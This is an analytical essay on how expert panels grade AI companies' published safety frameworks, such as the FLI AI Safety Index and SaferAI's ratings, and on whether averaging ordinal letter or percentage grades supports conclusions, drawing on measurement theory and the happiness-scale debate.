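# Averaging expert grades of AI safety frameworks: what small panels and ordinal scales can support

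## Safety frameworks, ordinal grades and the panels that give them

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI systems. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By 2025, twelve companies had a safety framework. Outside groups now grade these documents, often by asking a few experts to each place a framework on a ranked scale such as A to F. The company's score is then the mean of their grades after conversion to numbers.

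Whether a mean grade supports a conclusion about how good the frameworks are depends largely on how much quality separates one letter grade from the next and how much the experts' individual grades differed.

### What a framework contains and why outsiders grade it

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides a typical framework into four parts. Risk identification describes how the company's systems could cause a catastrophe, usually through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Risk assessment lists the tests the company will run for dangerous capabilities and the results that would count as a warning. Risk mitigation sets out the safeguards for each level of capability, including "red lines" at which the company will stop training or deploying a system. Risk governance covers who makes these decisions and who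 checks that the company keeps to them.

The evidence sheets in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, include details of OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. For each, it defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. The High level requires security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse and misalignment, and the Critical level can require a halt to development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models, but the company's leadership can override the group.

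Other companies set different thresholds for harm. xAI's is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, close to the definition in California's SB 53. Google DeepMind distinguishes "severe" harm from harm that is significant but not severe, without giving a number for either. Graders therefore have no standard checklist. They have to decide, for example, whether a clear number for a narrow set of risks is better than a careful description of a broad set, and two competent graders could well disagree.

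Alaga and colleagues argue for grading safety frameworks because they expect early ones to have serious shortcomings, which a close reader can find and a company can then fix. Public grades may also push companies to improve, since many want to be seen as responsible. Regulators may one day have to judge whether a framework is adequate and would benefit from practising now. Alaga and colleagues add that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that most members of the public cannot assess such technical documents themselves.

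SB 53 now obliges large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Under the EU AI Act, a company can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which also requires a framework.

These purposes require different things of a grade. A company that wants to know what to fix can work from the graders' written comments and ignore the letter grade. A league table has to rank the companies correctly. A regulator deciding whether a framework is good enough needs more than a correct ranking, because a C has to mean the same thing whoever gave it and whichever other frameworks were graded with it.

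### Terms for talking about grades

A *grader* is one expert on a panel, and a *grade* is the ranked label the grader picks, such as B or "partially addressed". These labels form an *ordinal scale*, which means they have an order but no known distances between them. A grader who gives one framework a B and another a C has ranked the first higher but hasn't said how much higher.

On an *interval scale*, equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius. If framework grades formed an interval scale, moving from D to C would take as much improvement as moving from B to A. That might be roughly true of some grading scheme, but it would need evidence, which verbal descriptions of the letters do not provide.

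*Coding* is the rule that assigns a number to each label. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives two codings for the same edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The full report uses A+ = 4.3, A = 4.0, A- = 3.7, B+ = 3.3 and so on down to F = 0, while the web page (2026) lists only whole letters, from A = 4 to F = 0. Under the finer coding, neighbouring grades are mostly 0.3 or 0.4 apart. But a D- on the usual American scale is worth 0.7, so the last step down to F lowers a company's score by about twice as much as any other step. Changing the coding can also change which company scores higher.

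*Latent quality* is the unobserved quality of a framework that the grades are assumed to reflect. Two frameworks with a C can differ in latent quality, since one may be just below a B and the other just above a D.

*Severity* is a grader's tendency to grade the same material lower than colleagues do. Suppose one grader gives three frameworks C, D and D, and a colleague gives them B, C and C. The first grader is more severe by one letter, but the two agree about the order.

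*Reliability* is the extent to which another grader or panel would give the same result. xAI's safety framework dates from August 2025. It got a D+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) that December and a D in July 2026, although the document had not changed. The panel and the surrounding evidence had changed a little in between, and graders may have raised their standards. Any of these could account for so small a drop.

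*Validity* is the extent to which grades measure what they are said to measure. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework, yet both hold a D- for safety frameworks in the 2026 Index. Reviewers gave them some credit for signing a set of industry commitments and having dedicated safety teams. That may be fair to the companies, but it means the grade covers more than the published document its name suggests.

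High reliability does not guarantee validity. If every member of a panel rewarded length, for example, they would agree closely about which frameworks are best, but their grades would measure length rather than quality.

### The GovAI rubric of 2024

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung wrote their rubric at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, when only four companies had published frameworks. The rubric is now more a part of the subject's history than of current practice, but it is still the most complete proposal for a panel that grades only frameworks.

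The rubric has seven criteria in three groups. Two concern effectiveness: credibility (would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it?) and robustness (does it allow for mistakes and surprises?). Three concern adherence: feasibility, compliance, and empowerment (do the staff who carry out the framework have the resources and independence to do so?). The last two, transparency and external scrutiny, concern whether outsiders can check. The criteria have 21 indicators between them, each a question for the grader to consider. For credibility, the questions are whether a clear causal path leads from the company's measures to lower risk, whether evidence supports that path, and whether relevant experts find it believable.

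Graders give each criterion a letter grade and use the indicators only as prompts. The scale has six tiers, from A to F. Each tier's description combines how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A grade of C means that the framework satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable room for improvement, and that the company's effort is slightly too low for the stakes. A grade of D means that the framework partially satisfies the criterion and has major room for improvement, and that the effort is too low.

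That bundling seems likely to make grades inconsistent. A small company could put in a great deal of effort and still produce a framework with major gaps, and the descriptions don't specify whether the effort or the gaps should count for more. Two graders who interpret the document the same way could then give it different letters.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to use the rubric. In a survey, independent experts grade each criterion, perhaps with written reasons, and the organisers report the average grade. They prefer more experts and mention a sample of more than 20, but concede that this will often be impossible because expertise is scarce and grading takes time. In a Delphi study, the experts grade once, see the group's grades and an anonymous summary of its reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and may then revise their grades. In an audit, a small team gets access to confidential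 documents and staff.

The proposal doesn't explain how to average the grades, which is the most important step here. It assigns no numbers to the six letters, so a reader has to guess the average of a B and an E. It does allow for publishing the variance of the grades alongside the average, together with the graders' reasons and main uncertainties.

They acknowledge several weaknesses in the rubric. Many criteria rest on abstract ideas that are hard to measure, so graders may score inconsistently and may struggle to tell tiers apart, especially the middle ones. Credible grading takes expertise that few people have. The list of criteria is probably incomplete, and a company can learn from a poor grade what to improve but not how. The rubric also has no weights, although the criteria surely differ in importance: a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else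 would deserve no praise. For that reason they advise against a single overall grade, though they expect readers to average the letter grades in their heads anyway.

In a footnote they sketch a formula for anyone who wants an overall grade after all:

$$(w_1 \times \text{effectiveness}) \times (w_2 \times \text{adherence}) \times (w_3 \times \text{assurance})$$

The weighted product is meant to penalize a low score in any one category and to let some categories count for more. It does penalize low scores, but the weights have no effect on the ranking because they multiply into one constant, $w_1 w_2 w_3$, which scales every framework's score equally. To make effectiveness count for more in a product, one would have to raise its score to a power. The formula appears only in a footnote, but it shows how easy it is to make mistakes when combining grades, even in a careful paper.

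The paper's only grades are for five hypothetical frameworks. In their survey of earlier work, Stelling and colleagues class the rubric among proposals that set out criteria without applying them, and they name nobody who has applied it since. They borrow some of its arguments for grading but score frameworks on their own criteria, and FLI does not use the rubric either. It is therefore still an open question how a panel of 20 experts would grade real frameworks from A to F.

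### The FLI AI Safety Index

FLI published the fourth edition of its Index in July 2026. Seven graders, most of them professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Safety frameworks are one domain, and the others are risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

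FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and from a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. They arranged it in grading sheets, one for each domain, with the companies side by side. The sheet for safety frameworks has four indicators: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. SaferAI, a nonprofit that runs its own ratings, developed these indicators and shared the evidence behind its ratings. FLI's own panel did all the scoring, but the shared indicators and evidence make the two organisations' results less independent of each other than they look.

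The graders received the sheets on 3 June. Each gave every company a letter grade, with an optional plus or minus, but only in the domains that matched the grader's expertise. The sheets describe a fixed standard for each letter so that graders judge companies against that standard and not against one another. For current harms, a C means occasional moderate failures, reasonable robustness and serious harms that are mostly under control. FLI also supplied a summary of relevant laws as background and told graders to rely on their own judgement.

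Within a domain, each grader decides how much each indicator counts. One may give most weight to whether a framework has measurable thresholds, and another to whether anyone independent can stop a launch. FLI calls this an "inherent tension" between expert discretion and consistency. Two graders can therefore agree on every fact and indicator and still give different letter grades. Averaging their grades also averages their priorities, which the reader cannot see.

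FLI then takes the mean of the graders' grades in each domain, and the mean of the six domain means. If $x_{gcd}$ is the coded grade that grader $g$ gives company $c$ in domain $d$, and $n_d$ graders took that domain, the company's overall score is

$$S_c = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{g} x_{gcd}\right)$$

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade, however many people graded it. Each grader's letter therefore has a weight of $1/(6n_d)$, where $n_d$ is the number of graders in domain $d$, and counts for more in domains with fewer graders. FLI does not give values for $n_d$ in its methodology.

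FLI appears to round scores down to get the final letters. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 earns a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. Its six domain letters are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which average 15.3/6 = 2.55 when converted to numbers. The published score is higher, which makes sense if FLI averages the domain means before rounding them. The scorecard shows domain results only as letters, so readers lose some information about the frameworks domain.

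Rounding can also turn a very small change in score into a change of letter grade. OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025 and 2.28 in July 2026, and its letter on the scorecard fell from C+ to C, though the text of the same report still gives it a C+. A single grader could cause a change of 0.03. If all seven graders took a domain, one of them would have to lower OpenAI's grade in that domain by one and a quarter letters. If only four took it, about three quarters of a letter would be enough. OpenAI's domain grades in fact moved more than its overall score, but three fell and two rose, so the changes nearly cancelled.

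The panel has changed from edition to edition. The first Index, in November 2024, had seven graders and six companies, and a second edition followed in July 2025. The third, in December 2025, had eight graders, eight companies and 35 indicators. For the fourth, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left the panel and Robert Trager joined, so six people graded in both. FLI kept all 35 indicators and added two under current harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in the Index they cite, so it must be one of the first two editions. FLI presents the stable indicators as a way to track companies over time. The safety framework indicators did not change between the third and fourth editions, but the panel did, so part of any change in a company's grade may come from a change in the graders' average severity.

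Differences in graders' severity can also distort comparisons between domains. FLI reports that existential safety is the weakest domain across the industry. Different sets of people graded different domains, so a harsh group in one and a lenient group in another would produce a gap even if the companies did equally well in both. Six of nine companies got an F in existential safety, so severity is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but nobody outside FLI can tell how much it explains. Comparing companies within one domain is safer. If everyone who graded the domain graded every company in it, a grader who marks a letter too low does so for every company, and the differences between companies remain.

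FLI keeps individual grades confidential and describes disagreement among reviewers only in scattered remarks. On governance, for instance, it says "reviewers diverged" over DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. The scorecard gives no range or standard deviation for any domain. FLI could publish the spread of grades without naming who gave them, though with seven well-known graders it might have to take some care to protect their anonymity.

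### SaferAI's assessment

At SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored only the frameworks, not model documentation or research papers, so a company gets no credit for good practice that its framework leaves out.

Each criterion comes with a checklist. For "Risk tolerance is at least qualitatively defined for all risks", the framework should state the greatest risk the company will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of damage. The scorer picks one of seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework does not mention the criterion's topic, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, 25% that it addresses it partially, 50% moderately and 75% well. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than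 a firm commitment such as "we will".

These percentages look more like measurements than letters do, but they are still ordinal labels with numeric codes attached. Stelling and colleagues explain that the scale has finer steps near its ends because telling absence from minimal presence takes more precision than telling the middle levels apart. That justifies adding a label between 0 and 25, but it doesn't explain why the distance from "partially" to "moderately" should be two and a half times the distance from nothing to a bare mention. Calculating the weighted averages assumes that ratio is meaningful.

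To combine the scores, the researchers weight each criterion by their own view of its importance, average within four dimensions (the same four that FLI uses as indicators), and then average the four dimensions with equal weight. Anthropic scored 26% on risk identification, 21% on risk analysis and evaluation, 41% on risk treatment and 49% on risk governance. The mean is 34.25%, published as 34%, the highest of the twelve companies. OpenAI followed at 33%, the median company had 18% and Cohere came last at 8%. OpenAI leads Anthropic on identification and on analysis, and Anthropic's one-point lead overall depends on its 14-point advantage in governance. Giving governance slightly less weight than the other dimensions could reverse their order.

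One researcher gave the initial scores for three dimensions, and a second gave those for governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency across companies and for sound reasoning, and the team discussed the scores until disagreements were minimal. This process produces a single reviewed score, whereas a panel average would reflect every grader's opinion, including any outlier. The reviewers were checking existing scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who scored separately. If the first researcher was severe and the review did not correct it, the severity affects three quarters of the final score. It would lower the companies' scores roughly equally, which would change their order little but pull down absolute figures such as the median of 18%.

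For all 780 pairs of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues publish the score, the passages from the framework that support it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, over 100,000 words in total. Readers can therefore check why a company received a 25 rather than a 50 on a given criterion. Their account of the process does not include the scores before review or the number that the review changed, so it gives no measure of how reliable the scores are.

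They also acknowledge that validity is limited, because the criteria test whether a framework describes a process and not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for having capability thresholds even if it set them so high that a dangerous system would not reach them. The assessment covers Anthropic's framework as it stood in May 2025, before a major revision in February 2026. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so these scores describe the earlier assessment.

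### What each publishes about disagreement

| Grading | Who grades | Scale | How grades are combined | What is published about disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and colleagues (a proposal) | Independent experts, ideally more than 20; or an audit team | A to F in six tiers, for each of seven criteria | Average per criterion, with no coding given; no overall grade advised | No real grades exist; the proposal allows for reporting variance and reasons |
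| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | Seven experts, not all in every domain | A+ to F, coded 4.3 to 0, for each of six domains | Mean of graders in each domain, then mean of the six domains | Selected comments; individual grades confidential; no measure of spread |
| Stelling and colleagues | Two SaferAI researchers score, two more review | Seven levels from 0 to 100%, for each of 65 criteria | Weighted average in each of four dimensions, then their mean | Reasons for every final score; no scores from before the review |

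The missing spread matters because very different panels can produce the same mean. Suppose seven graders all give a framework a C (coded as 2), so the mean is 2.0. If three of them instead give it an A (4), one a C and three an F (0), the sum is 12 + 2 + 0 = 14 and the mean is again 2.0. A scorecard would show a C in both cases, even though the first panel agrees that the framework is middling, while the second has three graders who think it excellent, three who think it worthless and only one who thinks it middling.

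## The mathematical argument about averaging ranked labels

A panel's mean depends on both the grades and the coding, which the organisers choose. They could make an A worth eight points instead of four without changing any grader's opinion. If that would put a different framework first, the ranking depends partly on the organisers' choice as well as the experts' opinions. Psychologists and statisticians have argued about this problem since the 1940s, and economists have more recently had the same argument about happiness surveys.

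### Stevens's rule

The psychologist S. S. Stevens wrote *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) in response to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured and had made little progress. Stevens thought its members really disagreed about the meaning of "measurement". He proposed counting any assignment of numbers by a rule as measurement, and then asking what kind of scale the rule produces.

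He tests which changes to the numbers leave a scale as useful as it was. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by one constant and adding another, which loses no information, so both are interval scales. On an ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, any new numbers work as long as they keep the order, so ranks of 1, 2 and 3 could become 1, 2 and 50.

In Stevens's view, a statistic suits a scale only if it still holds after any change to the numbers that the scale allows. The item at the median of a set stays at the median under any change that preserves the order of the numbers, but the item at the mean stays at the mean only if the new numbers are a linear function of the old ones. Stevens therefore lists the median under ordinal scales and keeps the mean and the standard deviation for interval scales.

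Measurement theorists later applied the same test to statements, as Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) recount in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. A statement about ordinal data is then meaningful only if it stays true, or stays false, under every order-preserving recoding. "The mean grade is 2.3" fails because recoding can change the mean. "Framework X has a higher mean than framework Y" might pass, because X could stay ahead under every recoding even though both means change. A league table consists of such comparisons, so this is the relevant version of the test.

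Stevens himself tolerated breaking the rule. He admitted that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that they averaged them anyway. He allowed this a "pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results, and saw no good purpose in outlawing it. But he warned that means on an ordinal scale are in error to the extent that the steps between labels are unequal. So it matters how unequal the steps would have to be to change a given conclusion, and one can calculate this.

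### When the order of two averages survives every coding

Suppose seven graders give framework X seven Cs and framework Y an A, two Bs, a C, a D and two Fs. If A, B, C, D and F are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, X averages 14/7 = 2.00 and Y averages 13/7 = 1.86, so X ranks higher.

If the letters are instead worth 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0, they stay in the same order and X still averages 2.00. But Y averages (8 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 1)/7 = 19/7 = 2.71, so Y leads by 0.71.

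To see why, think of each grade as a climb from F. Every grader who gives a D or better adds the step from F to D to the framework's total, every grader who gives a C or better also adds the step from D to C, and so on up. Number the labels from worst to best, let $c_k$ be the code for label $k$, and let $G_X(k)$ be the share of X's grades at label $k$ or above. Then

$$\text{mean}_X - \text{mean}_Y = \sum_{k=2}^{K} (c_k - c_{k-1})\,\bigl[G_X(k) - G_Y(k)\bigr]$$

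where $K$ is the number of labels. For the two frameworks, the pieces are:

| Label | X's grades at or above it | Y's grades at or above it | Lead | Step up to it, first coding | Step up to it, second coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | X by 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | X by 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 | Y by 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 | Y by 1 | 1 | 4 |

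X has more grades at C or above, but Y has more at B or above, so the cumulative shares cross between C and B. Under the first coding, the leads add up to 2 + 3 − 3 − 1 = 1, so X's average is higher by one seventh of a point. Under the second, they add up to 2 + 3 − 6 − 4 = −5, so Y's average is higher by five sevenths.

The steps in a coding can be any positive size. If X has at least as large a share of grades as Y at or above every label, and a larger share at or above one or more, then X stochastically dominates Y. No term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive, so X has the higher mean under every coding. If instead each framework has the larger share at or above some label, then making a step where Y's share is larger big enough gives Y the higher mean, and doing the same where X's share is larger gives X the higher mean. So, unless the two sets of grades are identical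 and always tie, the order of their means is the same under every coding exactly when one set stochastically dominates the other.

Dominance is a demanding condition. A framework with seven Bs averages 3.00 against Y's 1.86, yet it doesn't dominate Y, because Y has one A. The framework has 2 more grades than Y at D or above, 3 more at C or above and 4 more at B or above, but 1 fewer at A. If the other steps between grades are equal, Y averages higher only when the step from B to A is more than nine times as large as each of them, and few people would defend that coding.

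X's lead over Y is fragile. In the same sum, X's leads total 5 and Y's total 4, a ratio of 1.25, so Y has the higher average if the top two steps are more than 25% larger than the bottom two. In general, the order of two frameworks holds as long as the ratio of the largest step in the coding to the smallest is less than the ratio of the larger total of leads to the smaller.

### Unequal steps in published codings

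The Future of Life Institute's grade-point scheme spaces grades unevenly. The step from F to D- is 0.7, which is 2.3 times the smallest step. This spacing can affect which company ranks higher. Suppose two graders both give one company a D-, while another company gets a D+ from one grader and an F from the other. The first company averages 0.70 and the second 0.65. If the grades went up in equal steps, with F = 0, D- = 1, D = 2 and D+ = 3, the second company would lead by 1.5 to 1.0.

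That matters most near the bottom of the table, and 18 of the 54 domain grades in the 2026 Index are Fs. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud overall, 0.88 to 0.87. But the two have the same letter in five domains, and in the sixth, governance, Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F, so someone who saw only the letters would rank Alibaba Cloud higher. Rounding down could explain this, since an F could then stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7. Without the individual grades, nobody outside FLI can check which of the two would lead under another coding.

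The percentage levels that Stelling and colleagues use are also unevenly spaced, with steps of 10 to 25 points. A framework that scores 50, 0 and 0 on three equally weighted criteria averages 16.7%, while one that scores 25, 10 and 10 averages 15%. If the levels are numbered from 0 to 6 instead, the second framework leads by 1.33 to 1.00. Under SaferAI's coding, a company can therefore gain more from addressing one criterion moderately well than from addressing three weakly. That could be the right policy, and readers can test the coding's effect on the published scores.

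*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) stretches the scale much further. For the study, more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible work on AI security by importance and by cost-effectiveness. It recoded ratings of 4 and 5 as 10 and 100, which raised a standard deviation of 0.48 to 43.5. Ten raters split seven to three between 4 and 5 would produce both figures. Their opinions would differ by at most one label, but the recoding would make them look deeply split instead of nearly unanimous.

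The recoding can also change the order of priorities. Suppose ten raters all give one item a 4, and give another item two 5s and eight 3s. The first item has the higher mean, 4.0 to 3.4, and eight of the ten raters graded it higher. After the recoding, the first item's mean is 10, and the second's is at least 20 even if a 3 is recoded as 0.

### Football numbers and declared codings

The best-known reply to Stevens is a humorous story, Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). Its main character is a retired professor of psychometrics who taught his students never to average test scores but secretly averaged them himself. The university gives him a machine that sells cloth numbers for football shirts. When the first-year team complains that its numbers are too low, the professor asks a statistician whether chance could explain the low numbers.

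The statistician calculates that all the numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0. The 1,600 numbers the team bought have a mean of 50.3. The mean of a random sample that size would typically differ from the overall mean by about 16.0/√1600 = 0.4, but this one differs by 4.0, ten times as much. The probability of a gap that large is below 1%, whatever the shape of the distribution. The professor protests that shirt numbers aren't even ordinal. The statistician answers that the numbers "don't remember where they came from", and his conclusion about the machine is correct.

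Lord's point holds for panels too. When the FLI panel's grades are combined and weighted by domain, Anthropic has more grade points than OpenAI. This is a fact about the grades, and it is meaningful under any theory of measurement. One could also test whether two panels' grade points differ by more than chance would explain. But Lord's statistician was asking about the numbers, while most readers of a safety index want to know about the frameworks. To conclude that a framework with more grade points is better, they need to know something about the sizes of the steps between grades.

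Velleman and Wilkinson argue more generally that data don't have a fixed scale type, because the type depends on the question. In their example, guests at a reception received consecutive raffle tickets, and the winning number was 126. One guest used that number correctly in two ways. She checked whether it matched her ticket, which treats it as a mere name, and then looked around and doubted that 126 people were there, which treats it as a count.

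Velleman and Wilkinson also draw on the statistician John Tukey, who objected to treating scale types as all-or-nothing. If a measuring instrument has small errors that vary along its range, its readings aren't strictly on an interval scale, but "demoting" them to ranks would throw away nearly everything the instrument recorded. A panel's letter grades might likewise be unevenly spaced, but not wildly so. Even a true interval scale wouldn't settle every argument. Velleman and Wilkinson cite the psychologist Norman Anderson, who pointed out that one can record a process by its duration or by its speed. Suppose two drivers each cover 60 km twice. The first takes one hour and then three, and the second takes two hours both times. Their average times are equal, but the first driver's speeds of 60 and 20 km/h average 40 km/h, while the second driver's average is 30 km/h.

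Velleman and Wilkinson would have the analyst calculate freely, reach a conclusion, and then check whether the scale it requires is reasonable for the data. X's lead over Y does poorly on this check because it requires the steps between letter grades to be equal to within about a quarter, which nobody has shown.

Another defence avoids the measurement problem by treating a coding as a value judgment that the organisers declare in advance. "Permission is not required in data analysis," wrote the psychologist Louis Guttman, whom they quote. He thought an analyst needs to state which errors matter and how much. Football leagues make the same kind of judgment when they decide how much a win should matter. Many used to give two points for a win and now give three. The change can alter who wins a league, but people don't generally conclude that league tables are meaningless.

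The strongest defence of averaging is probably that it calculates expected value, which is especially useful when a panel disagrees. Suppose a regulator trusts all seven graders equally and treats each grade as one guess at how good the framework really is. The codes then represent the value of a framework at each level, and the mean is Y's expected value. A regulator who mainly fears worthless frameworks will make the step from F to D large and prefer X. One who thinks that only an excellent framework would prevent a catastrophe will make the step from B to A large and prefer Y. Neither is mistaken, because they value the levels differently. One framework dominates another if every regulator who prefers better grades to worse ones would pick it. The recoding to 10 and 100 could also be reasonable if the top security priorities really are worth about ten times as much as the next ones.

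But a coding can be defended as a value judgment only if someone made that judgment. FLI's coding comes from American school and university transcripts, not from any view about catastrophic risk. Organisers who do declare a coding as their own values can claim only that X scores higher on those values. A reader with other values can accept every grade and still disagree.

### The dispute over happiness scales

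Economists have tested these arguments on far more data than any safety panel will produce. In a standard American survey, people report whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Researchers often code these answers as 3, 2 and 1 and compare means across groups or years. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that such comparisons are almost never well founded.

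Part of Bond and Lang's argument is that in large samples the cumulative distributions almost always cross, so some recoding will reverse the ranking. They add that even when one distribution dominates the other, people who tick the same box needn't be equally happy. Group A might have the better set of answers, but if its "pretty happy" members are only just so, and group B's are close to very happy, B could still be happier on average.

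To rule that out with three answers, A must have nobody in the lowest category and B nobody in the highest, and A's share in the highest must be at least as large as B's share in the middle. In a companion paper of empirical results with the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) checked this condition for nine well-known findings about happiness and found that none met it.

Seven Cs dominate six Cs and a D, so they have the higher mean under any numerical coding that keeps the grades in order. But if the seven Cs were all close to a D and the other six were all close to a B, the second framework could easily have the higher average latent quality. Dominance ensures the same order for average latent quality only if a C stands for about the same quality in both frameworks. Finer labels help because a C+ covers a narrower range than a C.

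Researchers often deal with this by assuming that happiness has a normal distribution in each group, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Bond and Lang show that the assumption settles the order only if the groups have exactly equal standard deviations. Replace each happiness level $h$ by $e^{ch}$, where $c$ is positive, which keeps everyone in the same order. A group's mean becomes

$$e^{\,c\mu + \frac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2}$$

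so a wider spread now raises the mean. If group 2 has the lower mean but the wider spread, it draws level at $c = 2(\mu_1-\mu_2)/(\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2)$ and leads beyond that. (If the leading group has the wider spread, the mirror-image recoding, $-e^{-ch}$, reverses the order.) Framework Y overtook X in much the same way. The codes 1, 2, 4 and 8 double at each letter from D up, and Y had the wider spread.

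Their first test case is the Easterlin paradox, the observation that Americans have not become happier as the country has grown richer. If happiness is assumed to be normally distributed, its mean falls slightly as income per head rises. A mirror-image recoding with $c$ at about 0.68 removes the fall, and a larger $c$ turns it into a rise. The rise becomes statistically significant at the 5% level only when $c$ reaches about 2.25, a much heavier distortion.

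In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) reply that a possible reversal need not be plausible. They work through the same case, coding the answers 1, 2 and 3. As income rose, the share of "very happy" people fell, and so did the share of "not too happy" people, but only about half as fast. Mean happiness therefore fell. It would have risen if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". The 2.11 comes from the same division of leads that gave 1.25 for X and Y.

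No coding of the three answers makes that rise statistically significant. The lowest p-value is 0.13, and getting it requires counting "pretty happy" and "very happy" as the same. Bond and Lang get a significant reversal because their method lets happiness change with income within each category. Kaiser and Vendrik call this highly speculative, since the survey has no information about such changes. They also cite evidence that people use such scales in a roughly linear way, and in German survey data they find reversals impossible or implausible for almost every variable they examine. They concede that a ratio of 2.11 may be plausible, and that scales with only three answers seem to depart further from equal steps.

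The two sides also disagree about what a recoding means. Bond and Lang write that the findings depend on one's beliefs about the distribution of happiness or on the social welfare function one adopts. Kaiser and Vendrik want to separate these. Someone might give the lower step more weight because it covers a bigger difference in happiness, which is a claim about measurement, or because unhappy people deserve more concern, which is a moral claim. The same distinction applies to a safety panel, where evidence about how graders use letters bears on the measurement claim but can't settle the moral one.

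In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 coefficients, and ran experiments on how people use response scales. They found only mild departures from equal steps. About 60% of the results can change sign if every order-preserving coding is allowed, and about 25% can if only plausible codings are allowed. The second figure is much lower than Bond and Lang's argument suggests, but it is still a large share of the published results. Relative sizes were less robust than signs. The estimated trade-off between unemployment and income varied substantially even under mild recodings.

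Kaiser and Lepinteur measure unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the steps by its largest possible value, so equal steps score 0 and a scale with a single jump scores 1. FLI's coding scores 0.09 and SaferAI's scores 0.17. X's lead over Y can disappear at 0.06, for example with codes of 4.00, 2.95, 1.80, 0.92 and 0. Kaiser and Lepinteur describe codings at 0.1 as fairly close to a straight line, so the plausibility argument doesn't rule out a coding that erases X's lead.

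It's also unclear how far the happiness evidence applies to expert graders. Members of the public often rate their own lives on a row of evenly spaced numbers, whereas graders of safety frameworks choose letters with verbal descriptions, and an F covers both a very poor document and no document at all. Nobody seems to have tested whether experts treat the steps between those letters as equal.

### Which published conclusions survive

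Bond and Lang would accept few of the conclusions that people draw from averaged grades, while Kaiser and Vendrik would accept many more. Some findings in the published gradings don't depend on who is right, because they involve no averaging.

| Published finding | What it needs from the scale |
|---|---|
| Seven of twelve companies score 0% on internal audit (Stelling and colleagues) | Labels only; true under every coding |
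| Anthropic scores higher than G42, Cohere and Microsoft on having an executive risk officer, 75% to 25% (Stelling and colleagues) | Order only; true under every coding |
| Anthropic leads OpenAI overall, 2.66 to 2.28 (Future of Life Institute) | Dominance, or roughly equal steps |
| Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud overall, 0.88 to 0.87 (Future of Life Institute) | Something very close to the exact coding |
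| The gap between the best practice in the industry and the median company is widest for risk governance, at 55 points (Stelling and colleagues) | Roughly equal steps |
| A company that adopted every leading practice would score 54%, triple the median of 18% (Stelling and colleagues) | Equal steps and a true zero |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would probably hold under any reasonable coding, because its letter grade is higher in four of the six domains and equal in the other two. The letter grades don't prove this, since they are rounded means and OpenAI narrowly leads on risk assessment.

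The governance gap is 22 points wider than the next widest, so it could still be the widest if the steps between levels were somewhat uneven. The claim of "triple" is less secure. With equal steps between SaferAI's levels, a 10 would become 17, a 25 would become 33, and a 75 would become 67. Low scores would rise and high ones would fall, so the ratio would probably shrink even with the companies' frameworks unchanged.

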